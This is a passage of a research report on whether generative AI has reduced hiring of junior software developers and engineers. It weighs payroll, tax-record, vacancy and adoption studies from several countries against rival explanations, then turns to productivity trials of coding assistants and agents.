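The shift toward senior staff was weaker in other computing occupations, and Westby and colleagues found none in mechanical engineering. They chose mechanical engineering as a comparison because they considered it much less exposed to AI than software. However, in the payroll study's ranking, mechanical engineers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, next to industrial and manufacturing engineers. The two teams can't both be right, which fits the earlier warning that exposure scores are poor at ranking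 one kind of engineer against another. Much of the engineering in regulated fields is mechanical or electrical, so the vacancy evidence is more encouraging for those fields than a figure for "exposed occupations" would suggest.

Employers also raised their requirements for the jobs they still advertised. The average experience that firms ask for can rise because they advertise a larger share of jobs with senior titles, or because they ask for more experience under the same titles. To separate the two, Westby and colleagues recalculated the average twice, holding one factor fixed each time. Suppose that half of a firm's advertisements are for a "software engineer" with two years' experience and half for a "senior software engineer" with six, an average of four years. Later the split is 40 to 60, and the firm asks for three and seven years, an average of 5.4. With the original split and the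 new requirements, the average is five, so higher requirements added one year. With the original requirements and the new split, it is 4.4, so the change in titles added only 0.4. In the real data, too, higher requirements under the same titles explain most of the rise.

The 14% is more serious for graduates because of how the study defines junior jobs. An advertisement that used to accept people straight from university and now asks for three years' experience still counts as junior. The number of junior vacancies could therefore hold steady while the number open to beginners fell.

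Westby and colleagues also compared the skills mentioned in the remaining junior advertisements with each skill's trend before ChatGPT. Junior vacancies shifted toward problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not toward AI-specific skills. The examples of AI-specific skills, PyTorch (a toolkit for building neural networks) and a type of network used in image recognition, are skills for building AI models. The finding therefore leaves open whether employers value beginners who are good at using AI tools, and in 2023 few firms could have known how to ask for that.

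The decline was concentrated in larger firms and larger labor markets, which Westby and colleagues take as a sign that organizations with more resources reorganize sooner. It was also larger in industries that employ very few or very many software developers than in those between. The study's main estimates stop about a year after ChatGPT's release, well before coding agents could complete long assignments unaided. Any effect of those agents on job advertisements would be in addition to the decline the study measured.

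### Government records in the United States and abroad

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses US government records that link employers to their workers and cover far more employers than ADP's data. The records identify industries, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12%, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring. Greater exposure was linked to fewer young hires across most sectors.

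Tucker's period ends in mid-2025, when the ADP shortfall was 15%, so the two figures are fairly close. This gives some reassurance about the payroll data, since Tucker's records come from the government and don't depend on which firms use ADP. The comparison is rough, though, because an industry ranking counts a bank's cleaners along with its analysts.

Tucker also reports that the hiring rate had mostly recovered by early 2025. This means that the shrinkage is slowing, but graduates still have fewer openings than before, because the rate is hires divided by employment, and employment has fallen. Suppose a firm with 100 young workers used to hire 40 a year, a rate of 40%. It cuts hiring, its young workforce shrinks to 85, and it then hires 34 a year. The rate is back to 40%, but the firm offers six fewer first jobs every year.

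Sweden has better data than the United States because every employer tells the tax authority each month who is on its payroll. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues linked these reports to each worker's age and occupation. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. Almost all of the change came through hiring, and the change in separations was about a quarter as large. Swedish law generally requires employers to dismiss their most recent recruits first. Lodefalk and colleagues note that the rules make dismissals harder, so employers can shrink more easily by slowing hiring.

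The Swedish 5.5% and the American 19% measure different things. The Swedish estimate compares jobs within the same employer, which removes the effect of any company-wide hiring freeze. A software firm that stops hiring altogether contributes little to the Swedish estimate but a good deal to the American one. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar within-firm comparison on ADP data, they found a shortfall of about 7% for the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% for the next fifth, though the 7% figure is sensitive to which firms they include. The two countries' results are therefore closer when measured in similar ways.

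Lodefalk and colleagues report that Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen found no comparable fall in Finland with a closely related method. Lodefalk's team adjusted the Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, and the Swedish decline hardly changed, so the difference between the countries seems to be real. They suggest that Finnish vocational training may steer young people into jobs less exposed to AI. In Denmark, economists have found declines among early-career workers that resemble the American ones.

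Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of all private-sector jobs in Norway. From October 2022 to February 2026, employment across all ages grew by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. For young workers, they estimate the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at about zero, with a wide margin of error. They found some decline in selected occupations such as software development, but it does not show up in the total. Their young group runs from 21 to 30, so it mixes new graduates with people who already had several years' experience when ChatGPT came out, which could hide a fall confined to beginners. Norwegians use AI more than almost anyone else, so slow adoption is unlikely to explain the near-zero gap.

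Young software developers have lost ground in both Norway and the United States, but Norway's result is a reason not to generalize from one occupation to every job exposed to AI. For engineers, evidence from a single occupation may still be what matters, since a general office clerk and a test engineer have little in common beyond an exposure score.

The evidence from France and Canada is thinner. The French Treasury observes an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but says AI's total effect on jobs cannot be measured yet. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, from Statistics Canada, reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. According to a summary by redim.ca, coding-intensive jobs grew overall, but the gains went mostly to people aged 30 to 49 and employment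 of those under 30 stagnated, which is a milder version of the American pattern.

### What each kind of data misses

Payroll and tax records are the most reliable source on how many people work, but they use age as a stand-in for experience. A 38-year-old nurse who retrains as a programmer is a beginner, and a 25-year-old who left school at 18 may have seven years of experience. The records also don't show what happens to people who never get onto a payroll. A young engineer missing from an occupation exposed to AI could be unemployed, in graduate school or installing solar panels.

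Job advertisements record what employers say they want, which can differ from whom they hire. A firm can advertise a job it never fills, or hire ten people from one advertisement. Firms also hire some graduates through internships or university recruiting without posting the job publicly. Generative AI may have made the data less reliable too, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which it led employers to post more jobs that they had less intention of filling. Some advertisements also state no experience requirement. Westby and colleagues left these out of their main analysis and got similar results when they estimated the missing requirements from the rest of the text.

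Studies built on résumés, such as those by Hosseini and Lichtinger and by Lambert and Schindler, draw largely on online professional profiles. These list employers, job titles and career history, so researchers can track moves between firms and estimate seniority directly. But people choose whether to have a profile and when to update it, and a graduate who has not found work has little reason to do either. The companies that sell the data also infer seniority from job titles, and a title such as "engineer II" can mean different things at different firms. The choice of data can also change a result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work, whereas in the résumé data it did not.

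### What would settle the size of the fall

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data source as frequent records of every job in the country, with the worker's age and occupation. Sweden and Norway already have something close to it. US employers report each worker's wages to state governments every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. If they did, a researcher could repeat Tucker's study for software developers or aerospace engineers and settle most of the argument about ADP's sample. A useful history would take years to build, and occupations would still be missing for the period from 2022 until the change.

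The American Community Survey offers a quicker test because its later waves cover the period when the gap in ADP's payroll data kept growing. If the survey's gap for young workers rises well above 5 points as ADP's passes 20, the payroll data were an early sign of a national trend. If the survey's gap stays near zero outside professional and information firms, much of the fall in the ADP sample probably reflects young people taking jobs at other employers or in other industries.

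Neither source would isolate junior engineers in regulated fields, and none of the studies above does. An industry association could ask a few dozen makers of medical devices, avionics and control systems how many engineers with less than three years' experience they employed and hired in each year since 2019. The firms have these numbers in their personnel files. Counting engineers by experience would avoid the problem with age, and starting in 2019 would give nearly four years of hiring before ChatGPT for comparison.

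## Whether AI is the cause

If AI caused the fall in junior hiring, more juniors would have jobs today had nobody released generative AI. Economists can't observe that world, so they check whether juniors did better in jobs or firms that AI should have affected less. But jobs with high and low AI exposure also differ in other ways, and firms that adopt AI may have been changing their hiring anyway.

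### Rival explanations in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations on the ADP payroll records in which they found the 19% shortfall. For each of 608 occupations, they calculated the percentage change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026. Employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth.

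The researchers tested a rival explanation by controlling for it, which means comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI but alike in that respect. If higher interest rates had caused the gap, for example, it should mostly disappear among occupations equally sensitive to interest rates.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap for ages 22 to 25 (points) | Margin of error (points) |
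|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Suitability for working from home | −17.3 | ±7.8 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Of the three controls, only the share of graduates changes the gap much, cutting it in half. With all three, the gap is no longer statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a 19-point gap to a 3-point advantage for exposed jobs, so the data are consistent with either a large AI effect or none. For workers aged 35 to 40, the gap stays within 1.5 points of zero whichever controls are used.

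### Interest rates

Controlling for interest rates hardly changes the gap, but the control may understate how the 2022 rate rises affected software firms and banks. It uses estimates by Zens and colleagues (2020) of how employment in each occupation responded to interest-rate changes before 2020. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive by this measure, because trades such as construction are highly sensitive and barely exposed to AI. But they acknowledge that the measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed.

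Their argument that the fall began too early for AI to have caused it is harder to answer. OpenAI began letting businesses build ChatGPT's model into their own software in March 2023 and released a version of ChatGPT with corporate data protection that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

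Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of this. When they compare jobs within the same firm, as the Swedish study does, the decline among exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They conclude that other factors probably contributed to the earlier declines. Interest rates could plausibly have caused much of the fall in 2022 and 2023, but they don't explain the later decline well, since rates levelled off and then came down while the gap kept growing.

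Iscenko and Curto Millet also report that junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and that the junior ones stabilized sooner. Westby and colleagues found a larger fall in junior software vacancies in data from the same supplier, but they define "junior" by the years of experience an employer asks for, while Iscenko and Curto Millet use a label the supplier infers from job titles and descriptions. Employers mostly raised their requirements without changing the titles, so a count that relies on titles would miss much of the shift away from beginners.

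Young people in these jobs also lost ground in earlier recessions, before generative AI chatbots existed. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) ranked industries by AI exposure and applied that ranking to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. For each period, they calculated how employment of 22- to 24-year-olds changed in exposed industries relative to others, and subtracted the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. The relative fall since 2022 is about 16.3%, compared with 15.5% around the 2001 recession and 17.6% around that of 2008–09.

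The total is similar to those in the two earlier recessions, but the cause may be different. In both of those recessions, employment in exposed industries fell among older workers too. This time, the best estimate is that their employment rose slightly, although the margin of error includes no change. A general slump should hurt both age groups, so this difference is some evidence of a cause that particularly affects beginners.

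### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

In 2020 and 2021, office and software jobs did far better than in-person jobs. That boom was always likely to reverse. Frank, Sabet and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

A rough check of the payroll data suggests that the recent decline is more than a reversal of an earlier gain. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen about 17 points further.

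The pace of the fall is less favorable to the AI explanation. The relative position of exposed jobs fell 13 points in the roughly two and a half years before ChatGPT and 17 points in the three and a half years after, or about five points a year in both periods. If AI caused the later fall, it took over just as an earlier cause faded, and had nearly the same effect each year. This is possible, but a steady decline since 2020 also fits a slower change that began with the pandemic, such as remote work or disrupted schooling.

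The reversal was certainly large for technical staff. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) follows 5,414 large companies in the Americas and Europe that employ 38% of US programmers. Their technical hiring began falling in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. At companies that had still not bought Copilot by mid-2025, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the general contraction accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022.

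### Taxes on software development

Until 2022, a US company could deduct its developers' salaries from its income in the year it paid them. A provision of the 2017 tax law then required companies to spread the deduction over five years. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' salaries made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 of those salaries in the first year. It therefore owed tax on the remaining $900,000, or about $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate. This made developers more expensive just as borrowing costs rose.

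Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers is almost unchanged when they leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. The tax rule therefore can't explain why young accountants and receptionists have lost ground. But a test that leaves out developers can't show whether the rule hurt young developers, the group closest to this report's subject. The rule also covered other research spending, including spending by companies that design medical devices.

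Timing is a better test of the tax explanation for developers. Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States in July 2025. If losing that deduction had been the main cause, hiring of young developers should have begun to recover within a year or so. But the shortfall across all exposed occupations kept growing through June 2026.

### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train at a distance. It also spread mostly in office jobs, which tend to be exposed to AI, so its effects are easy to confuse with AI's. When Lambert and Schindler accounted for remote work, the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring weakened considerably.

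In the payroll data, the remote-work controls reduce the gap only slightly, to between 15 and 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at jobs that people can't easily do from home. Some of these, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, have high AI exposure. Even among these jobs, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, which remote work can't explain.

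It may not be possible to fully separate the effects of remote work and AI, because remote work may lead firms to adopt AI. Gregor Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) compares how common remote work was in firms' job advertisements in 2021–22 with how often their later advertisements mention generative AI. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, this research suggests that firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards. If moving work onto screens made it easier to hand to AI, controlling for remote work also removes some of AI's effect.

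Remote work also makes it easier to hire abroad. The evidence on tellers and receptionists counts against offshoring as well, since a company can't staff a front desk from another country. For software, Raymond and Dillon checked whether companies that bought Copilot shifted hiring toward India, the main offshore location for engineering. They found no sign of it, and if anything hiring slowed more in India than at home. These companies may still have been moving junior jobs abroad for reasons other than AI, but the studies here do not measure that directly.

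### Education

The share of graduates in an occupation is the only control that removes much of the gap, and economists disagree about what that means. Education may be a confounder, meaning that it affects junior hiring independently of AI and is also more common in AI-exposed jobs. People who were 22 to 25 in 2026 were in high school or college during the pandemic. If disrupted teaching left them less prepared, employers would have hired fewer graduates, and junior hiring would have fallen most in the occupations that rely on them, with or without AI.

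Alternatively, occupations that employ many graduates may be exposed to AI for the same reason that they hire graduates. Universities mostly teach codified knowledge, which language models also have. Comparing these occupations only with other graduate occupations would then remove much of the difference in exposure that the study is meant to measure, and the estimate of AI's effect would be too small.

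Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range. They also split occupations by the share of workers with degrees. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, young workers' employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed. Worse schooling for graduates can hardly explain that pattern. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young workers' employment declined overall, and AI exposure made little difference.

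Engineers are nearly all graduates, so the results for graduate occupations are more relevant to them. The payroll data show young people struggling across these occupations, with little evidence that they are doing worse in the ones more exposed to AI. AI may be affecting all graduate work, or something else may be, and comparing occupations can't show which.

Two other patterns in the payroll data favor AI as the explanation. Young workers' employment fell most steeply in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, and interest rates, schooling and remote work give no reason to expect that. Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI also fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This second pattern is only weak evidence, because those states may also have more of the companies that boomed and then shrank.

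### American firms that adopt AI

If AI is the cause, firms that use it should have cut junior hiring more than firms that don't. Few firms publish what software they use, so Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for signs of AI use in 199 million US job advertisements. They picked out the 603,152 that mention generative AI or a related tool, then used a language model to keep only those seeking someone to build AI into the firm's own work. This left about 132,000 advertisements for what they call "GenAI integrator" jobs. They counted any firm that had posted at least one as an adopter, which gave them 10,433 adopters among some 281,000 firms.

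The adopter label was checked against how employees describe their jobs on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of job descriptions mentioning generative AI rose about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 at other firms.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed nearly the same path at adopters and other firms. It then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. Most of the junior decline came from reduced hiring, since fewer juniors left adopters than before. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter gives much the same result, so a hiring freeze that affected all staff equally can't explain it.

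The method misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT without an official project, and firms that bought a finished product and needed nobody to install it. Counting these as non-adopters probably makes the estimated effect too small. Adopters are also larger, averaging 546 employees compared with 108 at other firms, and half of them are in information or professional services. Anything else that reduced junior employment at such firms after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for trends among juniors in each industry, and show that adopters' junior employment did not react unusually to interest-rate surprises between 2015 and 2021. But that period had no rate rises comparable to those of 2022.

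The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI adoption. Junior employment at the 10,433 firms labeled as adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of them had visibly adopted AI. Only about 500 had posted their first integrator job by then.

Because of this early start, Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms were acting in anticipation of AI. A firm that thinks AI will take over entry-level work within two years has reason to stop hiring for it now, because leaving a post empty costs less than laying someone off later. They point out that mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023, and that several large US companies publicly linked changes in hiring to AI in early 2023. They can't test this idea directly with their data. In a separate analysis, they track junior employment before and after each firm's first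 integrator advertisement. It is steady for the two years before the advertisement, starts to fall about six months afterwards and is 8% lower after two years. This pattern is consistent with AI use reducing junior employment, but it doesn't explain the early start.

### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of hours and earnings. About 43% of respondents said their employer encouraged the use of chatbots.

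Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues who did not use chatbots, by about 9% where employers encouraged their use. But the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed, so the tools did not cause it. Comparing changes instead of levels showed no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change either, within the same 2% margin.

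Most of these figures cover people who already had jobs, so they are little help in understanding what happened to graduates who never got one. A more relevant measure is early-career workers' share of employment in these occupations, which is about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. Even if the share had fallen by an extra third of a point at every workplace that encouraged chatbots, that would explain only about 0.14 of the 0.6 points.

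### How both results can be true

Imprecise data can't explain the contrast between the two countries. A third of a percentage point is about 4% of early-career jobs, while a 9% fall like the one at American adopters would have cut the early-career share by about 0.7 points, which the Danish records would have shown. If both studies are sound, they must be measuring different things.

One difference is what counts as adoption. Hiring someone to build AI into a firm's work is a bigger step than telling staff they can use ChatGPT. Most Danish employers in the survey had only allowed or encouraged chatbots, and workers mainly spent the time they saved on other tasks.

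Expectations about AI could explain the rest. If every software company hired fewer graduates because its managers had read that AI will soon write all the code, a company that bans chatbots would cut as much as one that encourages them. Comparing the two would show no effect, even though beliefs about AI caused both cuts. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates toward zero. The American method might still detect this effect, because the firms that expect the most from AI are probably the ones that later advertise for integrators.

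AI may also have had little effect in either country. American adopters may have been the firms that overhired most during the boom. Raymond and Dillon found that companies that later bought Copilot had hired much faster than others in 2021 and slowed more sharply in 2022. In their comparison of buyers and non-buyers before and after ChatGPT, buyers' technical hiring fell 10% relative to non-buyers', but their technical headcount rose about 7%. Researchers could therefore report that AI destroys jobs or creates them, depending on which measure they chose, and neither result would be reliable.

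### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

To get around this, Raymond and Dillon needed companies that adopted AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring. They used the timing of contract reviews at GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary whose platform companies use to store and review code. Large customers have these reviews on dates set in advance. Adding a new product at a review is much easier than arranging a separate purchase because the customer's legal, security and purchasing staff are already involved. When Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023, some companies happened to have a review in February, while others had to wait until autumn or later.

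The review dates were roughly random. Twelve months after a review, companies were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. They were no more likely to lose staff, and their total technical headcount was not measurably different.

The 7.6% fall is an average over all reviewed companies, but only about a fifth of them had Copilot because of the review. If Copilot caused the whole fall, its effect on that fifth must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that effect at 29% fewer technical hires per quarter, but the margin of error runs from a 61% cut to a 9% increase. The 7.6% is measured more precisely, so it is safer to rely on.

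Several checks support the view that Copilot caused the fall in technical hiring. Technical hiring did not fall after contract reviews held before Copilot existed, as it would have if companies were cutting their hiring budgets whenever they reviewed contracts. Hiring of accountants did not fall after the later reviews, so a company-wide freeze is unlikely. The fall in technical hiring also took about five months to appear and grew as companies rolled out the tool.

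The cuts fell on the junior jobs that involve the most coding. Raymond and Dillon had a language model score job descriptions by how much of the work was coding. Software engineers scored 47%, systems engineers 7%, and design engineers, who mostly work on hardware, chips and physical products, 5%. Among companies that adopted because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. In the four roles with the least coding, the estimates for junior hiring were slightly positive, although each is imprecise. Designing a pump's housing or running its bench tests is much closer to the work in those roles than to web development.

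This is the best evidence so far that AI itself reduces junior hiring, but it is still limited. Dillon works for Microsoft, though the company is unlikely to have wanted evidence that its product reduces hiring of beginners. The study covers established companies, and the graduates they turned away may have found work at smaller ones. It also ends in mid-2025 and measures an assistant that suggested code and answered questions, before coding agents came into wide use. Meng and Chen cite a study by Baird and colleagues that instead links Copilot adoption to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Without something like the review dates, though, such a link could arise because growing companies both hire more people and buy more tools.

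The evidence suggests that AI is one cause of the fall in junior coding jobs. Interest rates and the end of the boom probably caused most of the fall in 2022 and 2023, and AI's part has grown since. The evidence that AI is reducing graduate jobs outside software, including most engineering jobs, is much weaker.

### What would settle the cause

Raymond and Dillon's design would work for other products, because software companies usually sell upgrades through contracts with fixed review dates. Researchers could use it to test whether the more capable coding agents that businesses began buying in 2025 and 2026 cut junior hiring further. A vendor could provide stronger evidence by offering a new tool first to a randomly chosen half of the customers that want it. If enough of those customers were aerospace, medical device and industrial control companies, researchers could also estimate the effect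 in regulated fields separately, which nobody has done yet.

Neither design would show whether companies are hiring fewer beginners because of what they expect AI to do, since news about AI reaches every company at once, including those still waiting for the tool. To measure that, a statistical agency would have to ask the same employers each quarter how many beginners they plan to hire and what they expect AI to do for their company within two years. If companies that lower their expectations of AI start hiring beginners again while the others don't, expectations were holding hiring down. If hiring stays low even at companies that have given up on AI, something else is the cause.

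## How senior staff and AI-fluent newcomers compare

Most early experiments with AI found that it helps beginners more than experts. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of customer support in which AI assistance raised productivity by roughly 14% on average, with the largest gains for novices, and they cite similar results for writing and software. Beginners cost less than experts, so a tool that narrows the gap between them should make firms more willing to hire beginners. Firms have instead been hiring fewer junior programmers, which is puzzling if AI is one of the reasons.

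### Why a more productive junior can be less in demand

Experiments of this kind give everyone the same task, but juniors and seniors in a firm do different tasks, and AI can change who does which. Hosseini and Lichtinger picture a firm's tasks ordered from simplest to most complex, with juniors doing those up to some point and seniors doing the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks (displacement) and speeds up juniors on their remaining ones (productivity). If it speeds up juniors more than seniors, juniors also take over some of the seniors' simplest tasks, because it is now cheaper to have juniors do them (reallocation).

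Suppose juniors do 100 tasks, each taking one unit of labor. AI takes over 30 of them, and juniors do the other 70 at 1.4 times their old speed, which takes 50 units of labor. Juniors also take over ten tasks from seniors, which adds about 7 units. The firm now needs about 57 units of junior labor, 43% less than before, even though each junior is 40% more productive.

| Stage | Junior labor needed | Growth in output that would bring it back to 100 |
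|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | None |
| AI takes 30 tasks | 70 | 43% |
| Juniors do the other 70 tasks 1.4 times as fast | 50 | 100% |
| Ten senior tasks pass to juniors | 57 | 75% |

Experiments that time people on a fixed task measure only the 1.4. They can't detect the 30 tasks that juniors no longer do, so the trial results and the hiring data can both be correct.

The shift of tasks from seniors to juniors, which helps juniors, can easily be small. If AI speeds up both groups equally, no tasks move. Few move if seniors' advantage rises steeply just past the point where juniors' tasks end and seniors' begin, as it might between running a test on a pump and deciding whether the pump's requirements are safe.

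Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement and reallocation in job advertisements from a sample of 1,000 firms, using a language model to match each advertisement to standard tasks. In junior advertisements, mentions of the most exposed tasks fell relative to mentions of the least exposed ones by 15 to 17 percentage points more at firms that adopted AI than at other firms, a result of borderline statistical significance. They found no sign of reallocation, which would have made tasks that had mostly appeared in senior advertisements more common in junior ones, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest shift. If no tasks pass to juniors, demand in the example stays at 50, and the firm would have to double its output to need as many juniors as before.

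### Output has grown much less than code

Hosseini and Lichtinger hold output fixed in their model and acknowledge that growth could offset some of the loss. Software firms write far more code with AI, but their finished output has so far risen much less.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 using records of engineers' code, task lists and calendars. After firms adopted coding agents, engineers submitted 23% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a colleague reviews before they are added to the product. Completed work items, such as fixed bugs and finished features, rose only slightly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Engineering employment did not measurably change, though the estimate is too noisy to exclude a fall of up to about 14%.

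*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code but released only 30% more software, well short of the 75% in the example. App stores have gained many new apps since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps has not risen. Either the extra apps are poor or users take time to find them, and the data can't show which.

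Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still handle, and Chen and Stratton identify code review as the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. More experienced colleagues usually review juniors' work, so a junior's extra output takes up senior time. If a junior goes from submitting five changes a week to ten, and each takes a senior an hour to review, weekly review time rises from five hours to ten. A trial that times only the junior would count the doubled output as a gain and miss the extra five hours of review.

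### Trials and field data from the first AI assistants

The early software trials tested GitHub Copilot before it included an agent. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes two of them. In a controlled experiment, developers with Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than those without it, and less experienced participants gained more. Later field trials by Cui and colleagues covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a third large company, and found an average productivity gain of 26%, concentrated among juniors. Seniors who already knew their firm's code showed little or no measurable speed-up.

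METR's 2025 trial tested experienced developers on code they knew well. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had sped them up.

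The METR trial included no newcomers, so it can't show that they will catch up with seniors, although people often cite it as proof of that or as proof that AI does nothing for seniors. Someone new to those projects might have gained a great deal from AI and still taken twice as long as the developers who maintained them.

Data on everyday programming suggest the opposite of what Cui and colleagues found in their trials. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions to open-source Python projects from 2019 to 2024. Developers new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%. To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared each American developer's contributions at different times. Using AI for 29% of one's code, the US average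 at the end of 2024, was associated with 6.2% more contributions among senior developers. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain.

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that seniors interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes more quickly. Their results may also differ from those of the Copilot trials because the studies measured different things. The trials estimated the effect of giving people a tool at work, while Daniotti and colleagues tracked how much AI-written code people produced in open-source projects, which many of them contribute to in their spare time. Contributions are also a crude measure of output, since a beginner who uses AI to write one good change instead of three bad ones would appear less productive.

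### Who gains from coding agents

METR repeated its experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with a margin from 15% faster to 9% slower.

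Both figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Becker and colleagues conclude that AI probably did speed up experienced developers by early 2026, though their experiment can't measure by how much. The slowdown measured in 2025 therefore no longer applies to senior developers.

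Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when the code editor Cursor made its agent the default. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, he compared 24 organizations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. Those with access merged 39% more changes per week, and the share of changes they later undid did not rise significantly over the next six months. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, while less experienced workers accepted more of the suggestions from autocomplete.

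*The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz published by Cursor itself, reports that experienced developers write more plans before coding. According to the trade publication LeadDev, Sarkar's study suggests that agents may be moving programmers' work from typing code to instructing agents and judging the results, which would suit experienced people. However, acceptance rates don't measure productivity. Experienced developers may accept more code because they ask for it more precisely, choose more suitable tasks or trust the agent more.

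Microsoft's rollout of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, provides the largest recent comparison by career stage. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain did not fade over the four months.

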